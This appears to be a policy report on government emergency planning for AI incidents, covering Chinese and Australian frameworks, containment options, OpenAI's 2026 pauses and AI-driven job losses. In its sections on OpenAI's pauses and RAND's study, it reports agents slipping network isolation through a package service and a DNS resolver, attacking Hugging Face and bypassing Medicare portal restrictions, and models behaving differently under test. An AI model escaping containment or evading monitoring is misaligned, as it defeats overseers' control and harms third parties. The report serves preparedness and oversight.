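The Chinese documents differ a good deal in legal force.

| Document | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law, revised 2024 | Binding law | Four types of emergency, none of them specific to AI |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Instructions to officials, who can be held responsible for failing to plan or hold drills | Lead agencies, command rules and a duty to monitor AI security |
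| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding regulation | Registration and a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised 2025 | Binding law | A general commitment to monitor AI risks, with no new duties for developers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated 2025 | Guidance | Recognition of loss of control and weapons of mass destruction as AI risks |
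| TC260 emergency guide, 2025 | Guidance | Incident categories, severity levels and response steps |

The severity levels for AI therefore come from a document that companies are not legally required to follow. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft from the same series, describes the committee's practice guides as technical documents that offer guidance. The lack of legal force may matter less in practice, because TC260 wrote the emergency guide to help carry out the binding Interim Measures. A regulator investigating a badly handled incident could well ask why the company had ignored the guide.

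Guidance is also quicker to produce than law. The revised Emergency Response Law took two and a half years to go from a December 2021 draft, through another in December 2023, to the final text in June 2024 (Wei, 2024, *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*). The TC260 guide took nine months from draft to publication. China has no general AI law that could turn the guide's levels into legal duties, although the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy.

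### What China's measures leave out

Zhang and colleagues think China has a good foundation but object that its AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. AI Safety in China makes a similar criticism of the emergency guide, which mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and loss of control not at all. Enforcement has also focused on harmful content. In April 2026 the cyberspace regulator began a four-month campaign against AI-generated disinformation, content that harms minors and low-grade "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

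TC260 has not yet written an emergency procedure for the larger risks it has identified. The governance framework it published covers loss of control, and its February 2024 draft of a separate safety standard mentioned AI that could replicate itself or help make biological weapons.

Chinese regulators had a small test in early 2026, when technology companies and local governments quickly took up the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents and shut down any that behaved abnormally. Separate warnings from several bodies may be enough when the danger is lost files, but somebody would have to be in charge of all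 those bodies if an agent were spreading by itself.

Chinese officials grew more concerned about AI risks during the year. The five-year plan released in March called for a risk management system covering AI's whole life cycle, including emergency response, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* attributes the growing concern partly to the hacking ability of the best models.

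Chen asked for such a system, so the existing one is probably incomplete. The national plan requires the bodies responsible for each emergency plan to hold regular drills, but they do not have to publish the results, so it is also hard to know how well officials have rehearsed.

### The Australian argument

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the Australian policy charity Good Ancestors, argue that Australia should follow China in having an AI crisis plan (*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too*, The Strategist, 2026).

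Australia's crisis management framework assigns a lead and a national plan to each listed hazard, but AI is not on the list. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government promised to handle AI incidents within this framework and said it was evaluating how AI harms would fit. Grundy and Sadler fear that officials will treat AI incidents as cyber incidents by default, because that is the nearest category.

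The Australian framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, meaning that someone has read, altered or blocked something they should not have. The cybersecurity minister leads the response, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it, and officials follow the Australian Cyber Response Plan. Grundy and Sadler argue that some of the worst AI incidents would not involve any such breach. For example, a model that evades its operators and copies itself does harm through its own behaviour, even if nobody has hacked it.

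Under one proposal, the government would add AI incidents to its crisis framework as an explicit category and write a dedicated plan for them. Developers, data centre operators and AI safety experts would meet the government's crisis coordinators before an emergency. The plan would also specify who can authorise which measures, and officials would rehearse it.

China has a general emergency plan that mentions AI once, and a guide that deals mainly with content, data and cyberattacks. Grundy and Sadler call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, but that overstates what these documents cover. China has not named a lead agency for AI, and its cyber authority would end up handling many AI incidents. This arrangement is closer to what the Australian government proposed in December 2025 than to what Grundy and Sadler want. Their objection to using cyber rules is still sound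 and applies to China as well.

### An example: dangerous biological help

Suppose a developer tells the Australian government that its model has given an anonymous user in Australia practical help with making a dangerous pathogen. The model's safeguards failed without anyone hacking it, and other users could probably get the same help. As far as anyone knows, nobody is ill.

The table compares Australia's cyber arrangements with the kind of AI plan that Grundy and Sadler propose.

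| | Under the cyber plan | Under an AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Does it qualify? | Not on a strict reading, because there was no breach | Yes, as misuse of a frontier model |
| Who leads? | The cybersecurity minister, if officials use the plan anyway | A minister named in advance |
| Who is called? | Home Affairs and cyber specialists | The developer, AI safety experts and compute providers, plus health officials and police if the drafters remember them |
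| What would they try to do? | Find and repair a compromised system | Restrict access to the model or change its settings |
| What legal powers apply? | Cyber and critical infrastructure powers, which may not fit | The same powers, unless parliament adds others |

Under the cyber plan, officials could spend the first few hours deciding who should handle the incident. Cyber specialists would look for an intruder and find none. The urgent jobs would be for the developer to stop the model from giving the same help again, the police to find the user, and biologists to judge whether the instructions would work.

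Companies draw a similar distinction. *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw's presentation on incident response at Google, separates cybersecurity incidents from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic.

The Chinese guide would work somewhat better, because the answer might count as a content incident. But the grade could be too low. The service is still running, the company has lost almost nothing, and society has not yet been harmed, so a team that scored only the damage so far might choose Level 4 and send a routine report. The national plan's rule about events that could become much worse would correct this if an official recognised the danger and applied the rule.

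An AI plan would bring the right people together sooner, but it would not give them new legal powers. Grundy and Sadler acknowledge this and want the government to review Australia's critical infrastructure law, which does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk. If an American developer refused to help, Australian ministers might have few options except diplomacy.

The lead might also have to change during an emergency, so it would be a mistake for a plan to name one leader for the whole of it. A technology minister could reasonably take charge while the problem was a model giving dangerous answers. Once patients began arriving at hospitals, health officials would need to take over, while the technology ministry kept dealing with the model.

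### Whether AI needs its own category

The opposing view is that general emergency plans already deal with consequences, whatever caused them. Doctors treat an infection the same way whether or not someone used AI to help design the pathogen. Engineers restore a power grid in much the same way after a storm, a software error or an AI-enabled attack. On this view, an extra category adds paperwork and gives departments another source of disagreement.

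Officials may not know at first that AI is involved in an incident. Hugging Face could tell in July that its attacker was an AI agent, but a less careful victim might not have known. An AI plan that could start only after investigators had confirmed the cause would often start too late. People would also argue over what counts as an AI incident, since so much ordinary software now contains AI.

The biological example is difficult for this view because there are no consequences yet. Officials would activate a health emergency plan when people fell ill, or when they had good reason to expect that people would. By then the government would have missed its best chance to prevent the harm. Treating the patients would also not stop the model from helping someone else.

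The cause of an emergency matters most when a government is trying to prevent harm or stop it from recurring, while rescue, treatment and repair depend more on the consequences. A government can cover both by keeping its existing command system and giving one agency responsibility for the AI side of any emergency. That agency would lead when a model was dangerous but nobody had yet been hurt. If the incident turned into an epidemic or a blackout, the department that usually handles such events would take command, and the AI agency would advise it and deal with the developer.

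This arrangement does not require a separate AI command centre, but the government does need to put AI on its list of hazards. Listing it gives departments a duty to write a plan, find staff and hold exercises, which nobody would have a reason to do if the government only stated that existing plans cover AI.

### Choosing the triggers

A trigger can be based on harm or on capability. The TC260 levels mostly measure harm, such as business losses and damage to society. This makes them fairly easy to apply after an incident but less useful before one. A capability trigger starts a response when tests show a model could do something dangerous, even if nobody has used it that way.

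In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this second kind. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's release or further development. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, so the model in the example might have triggered a response during testing.

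Zhang and colleagues want to make similar commitments compulsory. Each frontier developer would write a policy setting out its capability thresholds, the tests it will run and the safeguards it will add at each threshold. Regulators could refuse to register a model without such a policy. The proposal fits China's first two phases, preparedness and monitoring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it offers less for response and recovery. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

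Voluntary thresholds have a mixed record. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the end of 2025. Anthropic had published a policy, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company gains little by stopping while its competitors continue. If a government relied on companies' own thresholds, the companies could change them just before an emergency.

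Governments should probably use several triggers, with the response growing as the evidence gets stronger. A test result suggesting that an AI model has a dangerous capability might be enough for a duty officer to call in experts that day. Evidence that someone had used the capability outside a laboratory could activate the crisis plan. Only serious harm, or strong evidence that it was close, would justify declaring a legal emergency. Officials could then respond before they were certain, and a false alarm at the first stage would take up only a few people's time.

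### Limiting emergency powers

Governments would be tempted to misuse emergency powers over AI, which could let them take a popular service offline, inspect private conversations or seize a company's computers. TC260's example for Level 1 is misinformation that threatens national security, and a government could stretch that phrase to cover a true story that embarrassed it. A narrower definition, based on physical harm or the failure of essential services, would be harder to abuse.

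Emergency powers could also last too long. Unlike a flood, an AI emergency may have no clear end, because nobody can recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded. Ministers could argue for years, perhaps correctly, that the danger was still present.

China's national plan has some safeguards. Measures must be proportionate to the possible harm, and the authorities must return property they take or pay compensation for it. The body that starts an emergency response also has to end it. This makes clear who is responsible, but it leaves officials to judge when to give up their own powers. The plan sets no maximum duration for a response and doesn't require the legislature to vote on extending one. Local authorities can also close off areas or suspend work during the warning period, before the expected emergency has happened.

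Some democracies have stricter rules. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can make new regulations, but must take those to Parliament too. Canada's Emergencies Act also sets a 30-day limit for a public order emergency. It requires the government to ask both houses to confirm the declaration, and it provides for an inquiry afterwards. The government used the act against protesters in February 2022, and banks froze some of their accounts. The government revoked the declaration after nine days, and the inquiry later examined in public why it had used the act.

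A time limit is weaker when renewal becomes routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Legislators reviewing an AI emergency could also struggle to see the evidence, because much of it could be classified or belong to a private company. They would need a small committee with security clearance and its own technical advisers to examine it. Otherwise they would have to rely on the government's summary when they voted.

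Without published triggers, a government may use whatever power is available, as the US government did with its export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026. The government may have had good reasons, but other developers could not tell what would lead to a similar order against them, and the public had no agreed standard for judging the government's decision.

Publishing every detail would be risky, because a developer could design a model to score just below a known threshold. A government could publish the kinds of event that count as an emergency, who decides and how long each power lasts, while keeping the exact tests confidential. It could also put some powers into ordinary law. If a regulator could already order a developer to suspend a dangerous model for a few days, with a quick appeal to a court, ministers would have less reason to declare an emergency.

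## Containing an AI incident

Whoever takes charge of an AI emergency has five main ways to stop the harm from spreading. In rough order of severity, they can restrict who uses the model, change its settings, withdraw the service, isolate the systems it has affected, or have the companies that supply its compute shut it down. Governments can do almost none of this themselves, so ministers usually have to ask a company to act or, where a law allows, order it to.

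### The response options

The speeds in this table are rough estimates and assume that the company cooperates.

| Option | Who can do it | Authority | Speed | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | The developer, sometimes on a regulator's order | Terms of service, privacy or AI law | Minutes for one account, about a day for a country | Legitimate users lose the model too |
| Change settings | The developer | Its own discretion, or a regulator's request | Hours for a filter, weeks for retraining | Tools built on the model refuse requests or answer differently |
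| Withdraw the service | The developer, sometimes on a government's order | AI law, export controls | Minutes once the company decides, days or weeks through legal channels | Every customer's tools stop at once |
| Isolate affected systems | The organisation that runs them | Ownership, or critical infrastructure law | Minutes to hours | Anything that shares the network |
| Stop the compute | A cloud company or data centre operator | Mostly contracts | Minutes once it has found the right machines | Possibly other customers' work |

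A developer can limit a model to people it has vetted. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes two such schemes at OpenAI, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists. In an emergency, a developer could cut off the general public while letting approved hospital security teams keep their access.

A regulator can also get a model blocked across a whole country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. The service returned four weeks later. The authority used privacy rules, which would be harder to apply to a model that was helping someone attack a power station. A national block also leaves the model running everywhere else, so an attacker abroad could still use it.

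Changing a model's settings disrupts customers less. The developer can make its filters stricter or remove tools such as web browsing. But stricter filters can also block defenders. Guardrails on American models stopped Hugging Face from using them to trace the July attack, and a hospital laboratory could meet similar refusals when asking about a pathogen during an outbreak. Settings may also change without customers knowing, so a tool that a hospital has already tested could start giving different answers without warning.

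A government needs firmer legal authority to withdraw a service if the developer objects. China's Interim Measures let regulators suspend a generative AI service when the provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that does not comply. The Commission may hold a dialogue with the developer first, so the procedure is better suited to a problem that develops over weeks than overnight. The United States used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Many other governments would have to persuade the developer to withdraw the service.

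Dependence on AI matters most when a model is withdrawn. A bank that uses the model to screen payments for fraud has to choose between holding payments and letting them through unscreened. Doctors who use it to write up their notes can go back to typing. But if a hospital uses it to sort referrals by urgency, a backlog builds up and nobody knows which patients can't wait. A ministry that uses it to check benefit claims would start paying people late.

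A developer could reduce this damage by cutting off essential services last and closely monitoring their use of the model while they switch to another model or to manual procedures. It would have to know which users provide essential services, but many hospitals and ministries buy AI inside another company's software, so the developer sees only that company's account. A crisis plan could fix this cheaply by keeping a list of essential services, the models they rely on and the people to call.

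Isolation is the only option victims can use without help, as Hugging Face did in July. Governments can sometimes compel it. Australia's critical infrastructure law lets ministers direct the operator of an essential asset during a serious cyber incident and, as a last resort, lets its signals intelligence agency step in. But disconnecting a network that carries a hospital's test results can do as much harm as the intruder.

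Shutting down the computers running a model is a last resort for when the developer will not act or no longer controls the model. If a model were running on cloud accounts it had broken into, the cloud company might be the only one able to switch it off. But cloud companies do not routinely inspect what their customers run, and copies could be spread across several providers and countries. A government can only request a shutdown if none of the machines are in its country. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so a government can only isolate affected systems and shut down the computers it finds running the model.

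### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026. Those pauses are the best available evidence of how fast a developer can stop its own model.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

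OpenAI had been slow to understand what was happening. The models got online through an internal service that supplies software packages. According to 日本時事新聞, that service became unstable on 4 July and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI did not discover the agents' attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. If both dates are right, the company had been treating the problem as a security incident for about two weeks before it found the attack.

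In August OpenAI announced a stricter rule. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Staff missed that limit on 20 September. An agent training on a search task was supposed to be offline, but it sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, which translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

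Sending questions to a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October because the escape had exposed a gap in controls it had just rebuilt. The company added blocks at two independent layers of the network, abandoned the training run for the model involved and planned a new one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards, including a central system called Control Room. According to 日本時事新聞, Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the frontier models stop too. The delay comes from stored copies of the permissions that let models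 run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

With a working 35-second halt, staff could have ended the September run in under 20 minutes instead of about two and three-quarter hours. They would have spent nearly all of those minutes noticing and confirming the problem. Faster detection and a duty officer with clear authority to use the switch would therefore help far more than a faster switch. A halt also can't undo what a model has already done. The July attack compromised accounts across four services, and their owners would have had to secure them however quickly OpenAI stopped the models.

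A model is easiest to stop during research, because no outside customer depends on it yet. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model behaving well. After release, stopping the model would also cut off the hospitals and banks that use it.

### What governments knew and could have required

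As far as the public record shows, governments learned of the September escape when everyone else did, from the report OpenAI published five days later, on 25 September. In June an OpenAI agent had got round restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records.

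American law did not require the company to do better. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that developers have no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents. California's reporting law did not cover the July breach, and it probably didn't cover the September escape either, because the escape did less damage.

A government would have found it hard to order the pause. Export controls govern transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they are an awkward way to stop a training run in an American data centre. The EU's powers target models on the European market, and this model was internal. The American review of new models was voluntary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, August 2026).

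OpenAI therefore also decided when the pause would end. It required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have testers attack the system again. Both conditions are sensible, but no outside body had to agree that OpenAI had met them. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

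After an AI system escapes, a government could legally bar its developer from restarting training until a public body has seen the evidence. That body would need staff who could judge the evidence within days. Otherwise the rule would either halt training for months or become a formality.

### RAND's study of loss of control

A year before the July breach, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how prepared governments and developers were for a loss of control over autonomous, general-purpose AI systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, their report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looks for gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

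They find no agreement about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs to watch for, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient, and warn that any measure may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. For detection, governments depend on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently when tested.

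The events of 2026 support much of this. In both escapes, the models got past network isolation through a supporting service, the package supplier in July and the DNS resolver in September. But conventional security can work, as it did in July when Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own. Neither case tests the report's worst scenario, because the models never gained lasting control of enough resources to resist a shutdown.

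The study makes these recommendations to governments, some of them shared with developers and AI safety institutes:

- agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it
- share information more widely, and track compute
- consider making developers report risks and incidents
- set up disclosure channels and protection for developers' staff who raise concerns
- coordinate across sectors and countries
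- strengthen the security of model weights and algorithms
- promote a stronger safety culture and systems designed to be secure from the start

California has since acted on reporting and staff protection, though with the weaknesses described earlier. A larger gap in the containment advice is that Somani and colleagues don't recommend a power to order a halt, which a minister would need if a developer hesitated. They ask developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, but the containment tasks they give governments are mostly about prevention. Their proposal to track compute would at least help officials find the machines.

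### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre found that the techniques were not new, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper to carry out. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

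Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't separate these from other breaches, and one break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

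The British finding is good evidence that this wave mainly called for better cyber defence. A hospital that installs security updates promptly and requires a second login step is safer whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Most options for controlling a model would also have done little against open models that attackers had already downloaded. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly blames decades-old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI has an interest in that explanation because it spreads responsibility to everyone who runs a computer, but the British centre independently reached much the same view.

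Even if better cyber defence is all that's needed, it will be hard to achieve. Many organisations haven't followed security advice they've had for years, and they suffer the consequences sooner when attacks are cheap and persistent. An eightfold rise in breaches would also strain incident response teams even if every breach were simple, because each victim needs someone to find the intruder, restore the data and tell the customers.

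An AI plan could have helped in two narrower ways. Officials in regular contact with the developers could have passed on evidence of resold accounts and had them closed. Staff who followed model testing could have told hospitals and utilities how long they had before stronger tools became widely available. The British centre's finding covers only one autumn's attacks, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the Astra models suggest that later ones could be harder to stop. A government that had to choose in October would have been right to fund basic security first, but it would still have had no way to deal with an escape like September's, when the urgent task was to stop a model inside a company.

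### Bringing in experts quickly

Nearly every option above requires officials who can understand what a developer tells them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, examines how the US government could build surge capacity, meaning specialist staff and resources it can bring in at short notice.

They outline seven plausible crises for the next two to five years, including AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the use of a model to design biological agents, and a deployed defence system failing and causing unintended military escalation. Each crisis requires a different mix of expertise. Responding to an attack on a power grid takes engineers who know the grid and people who can interpret a model's logs, but neither group would be much help in judging whether a pathogen design would work.

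The federal government has some capable teams, but O'Brien and colleagues find that they are often small, overstretched and too specialised for a crisis that crosses several fields. Most of the relevant experts work in companies, universities, research centres and non-profits, and federal hiring typically takes months. Security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules also slow down legal shortcuts such as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits.

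Pay makes permanent hiring harder. In 2025 the highest salary on the general federal pay scale was $195,200, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earned over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Experts who join may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

The main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts from different sectors who get security clearances in advance and can be called up by the government in a crisis. O'Brien and colleagues also want agencies to list the AI security experts they already employ and to sign "zero-hour" contracts with firms in advance, which the government can activate when it needs help. Their other recommendations include wider hiring powers, faster clearances and better technical recruiters.

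Such a reserve could have helped during OpenAI's September pause, which lasted 11 days. That was long enough for members with clearances to examine OpenAI's repairs before training resumed, but far too short to hire anyone. The reserve could not have helped during the two and a half hours when the model was still running.

Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. An engineer from a rival firm could learn trade secrets while investigating an incident, and one from the affected firm would be judging colleagues. If an emergency affected several companies, they would want their engineers back just when the government needed them. The reserve could ask company engineers to help with repairs and let people from universities and non-profits decide whether a model is safe to restart.

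In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, which places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The fellows fill ordinary technical jobs, so they strengthen agencies but don't give them a reserve of experts. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. It suggests $100 million for a Pentagon pilot, which would cover pay and security clearances. Letting members keep their jobs would make more experts willing to join, but it would worsen conflicts of interest.

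### American readiness since November 2025

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assessed the whole federal system and found it insufficient. Expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies, and the government depended on information they shared voluntarily. CNAS expected this to work less well as the companies had more to lose from openness. It opposed heavy regulation, but argued that a badly handled disaster could set back American AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

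CNAS wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to become the lead agency for AI risks, with enough money to do the job. For incident response, it recommended closer links between agencies, a role for AI companies in updating federal cyber response guides, and regular tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through decisions in an invented crisis. It also proposed a process for reviewing incidents, and it called for talks with other countries, including adversaries, about responding in real time.

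A year later, the government has earlier access to new models through the voluntary framework of June 2026, but CAISI's position has changed less. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the Trump administration, complains that no statute authorises the centre and that it is underfunded. After the Hugging Face breach, CNAS (2026) still listed expanding the government's ability to evaluate risks through CAISI as one of its four immediate priorities.

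The prediction about voluntary sharing has turned out partly right. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents since July, which is more openness than CNAS might have expected. But the disclosures began after an outside company discovered an attack. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom CNAS cites, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than those that stay inside their own systems.

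Reviews after an AI incident are still improvised. MacKenzie reports that after the July breach, a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders had to ask the Trump administration to open an independent investigation. The breach also prompted a Senate investigation. OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. By contrast, the United States has a permanent federal investigator for plane crashes, with legal powers to obtain evidence.

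## How fast AI is displacing workers

Job losses from AI have so far built up over years, whereas an AI safety incident can do its damage in minutes. By late 2026, economists had found no mass unemployment caused by AI in the United States or Denmark, where the evidence is best. But they had found that young Americans were finding it increasingly hard to get hired in the occupations most open to automation.

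### From a capable model to an unemployed worker

A new AI ability displaces workers only if a model can do a paid task well enough, employers adopt it, and they decide that they need fewer people. Even then, unemployment rises only if the people they dismiss or don't hire fail to find other jobs.

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do, or help with, many of its tasks, even if no employer has adopted the technology yet. In a March 2026 study summarised by Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured exposure by what people used the company's model Claude for. They found much less exposure than theoretical lists of automatable tasks imply. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and mechanics, had almost no exposure because current models can't do physical work.

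Employers have a reason to adopt AI because it saves money, but its unreliability holds them back. A human agent costs $2 to $10 a call and an AI agent will cost pennies, according to *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But a few well-known companies let call centre staff go and rehired them soon afterwards, and customers strongly prefer talking to a person. Better models could fix the reliability problem quickly, but customers may take longer to change their minds. Adoption also depends on how much employers support it. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that 28 per cent of workers in highly exposed occupations used chatbots daily if their employer encouraged it and provided tools and training, compared with about 7 per cent if their employer did none of this.

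AI adoption reduces jobs only if demand grows more slowly than productivity. In one 2025 study, AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. A company with a fixed number of calls would need about 13 per cent fewer people (1 − 1/1.15). If lower prices brought in 15 per cent more calls, it would need as many people as before.

Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) estimates that 30 to 45 per cent of staff in American contact centres leave each year, so a centre could shrink its workforce by a fifth in a year just by not replacing some of the people who leave. This hurts those who would have been hired, who are mostly young.

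### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same American firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of different ages.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations rose by about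 10 per cent.

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use AI to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. They can largely rule out higher interest rates and a slump in the technology industry, because the gap remains when they adjust for interest rates and when they exclude the technology industry. Education is harder to rule out. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and with further adjustments it is no longer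 statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else may be hurting young graduates. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging during the pandemic, although by November 2022 the exposed jobs had roughly regained their earlier relative position.

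Several results from the second half of 2026 also link exposure to AI with weaker employment. *Graduating into Disruption*, a working paper that the US Census Bureau published in September, found that new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into worse-paid industries. The paper covers college majors, whereas the ADP study covers occupations. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, reports that many of these graduates went to work in shops and restaurants. Smith (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it completes more efficiently than people. Goldman Sachs found weaker job growth since late 2022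 in the industries most exposed to AI automation, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to 이 (2026), in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도*.

A larger estimate, 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, needs more caution. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take it from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which compares white-collar employment of about 31.9 million with the 33.4 million that the 2005–2019 trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the size of the shortfall depends on which trend is used, and the researchers accept that interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may explain some of it.

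### Evidence that little has changed

Humlum and Vestergaard had data on which workers and firms had adopted AI, which the American payroll study lacked. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived.

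The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and effects larger than 2 per cent were ruled out. One reason is that 85 per cent of users put the time they saved into other tasks at work. As in the United States, fewer young people in Denmark were working in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had cut young workers no more than other firms.

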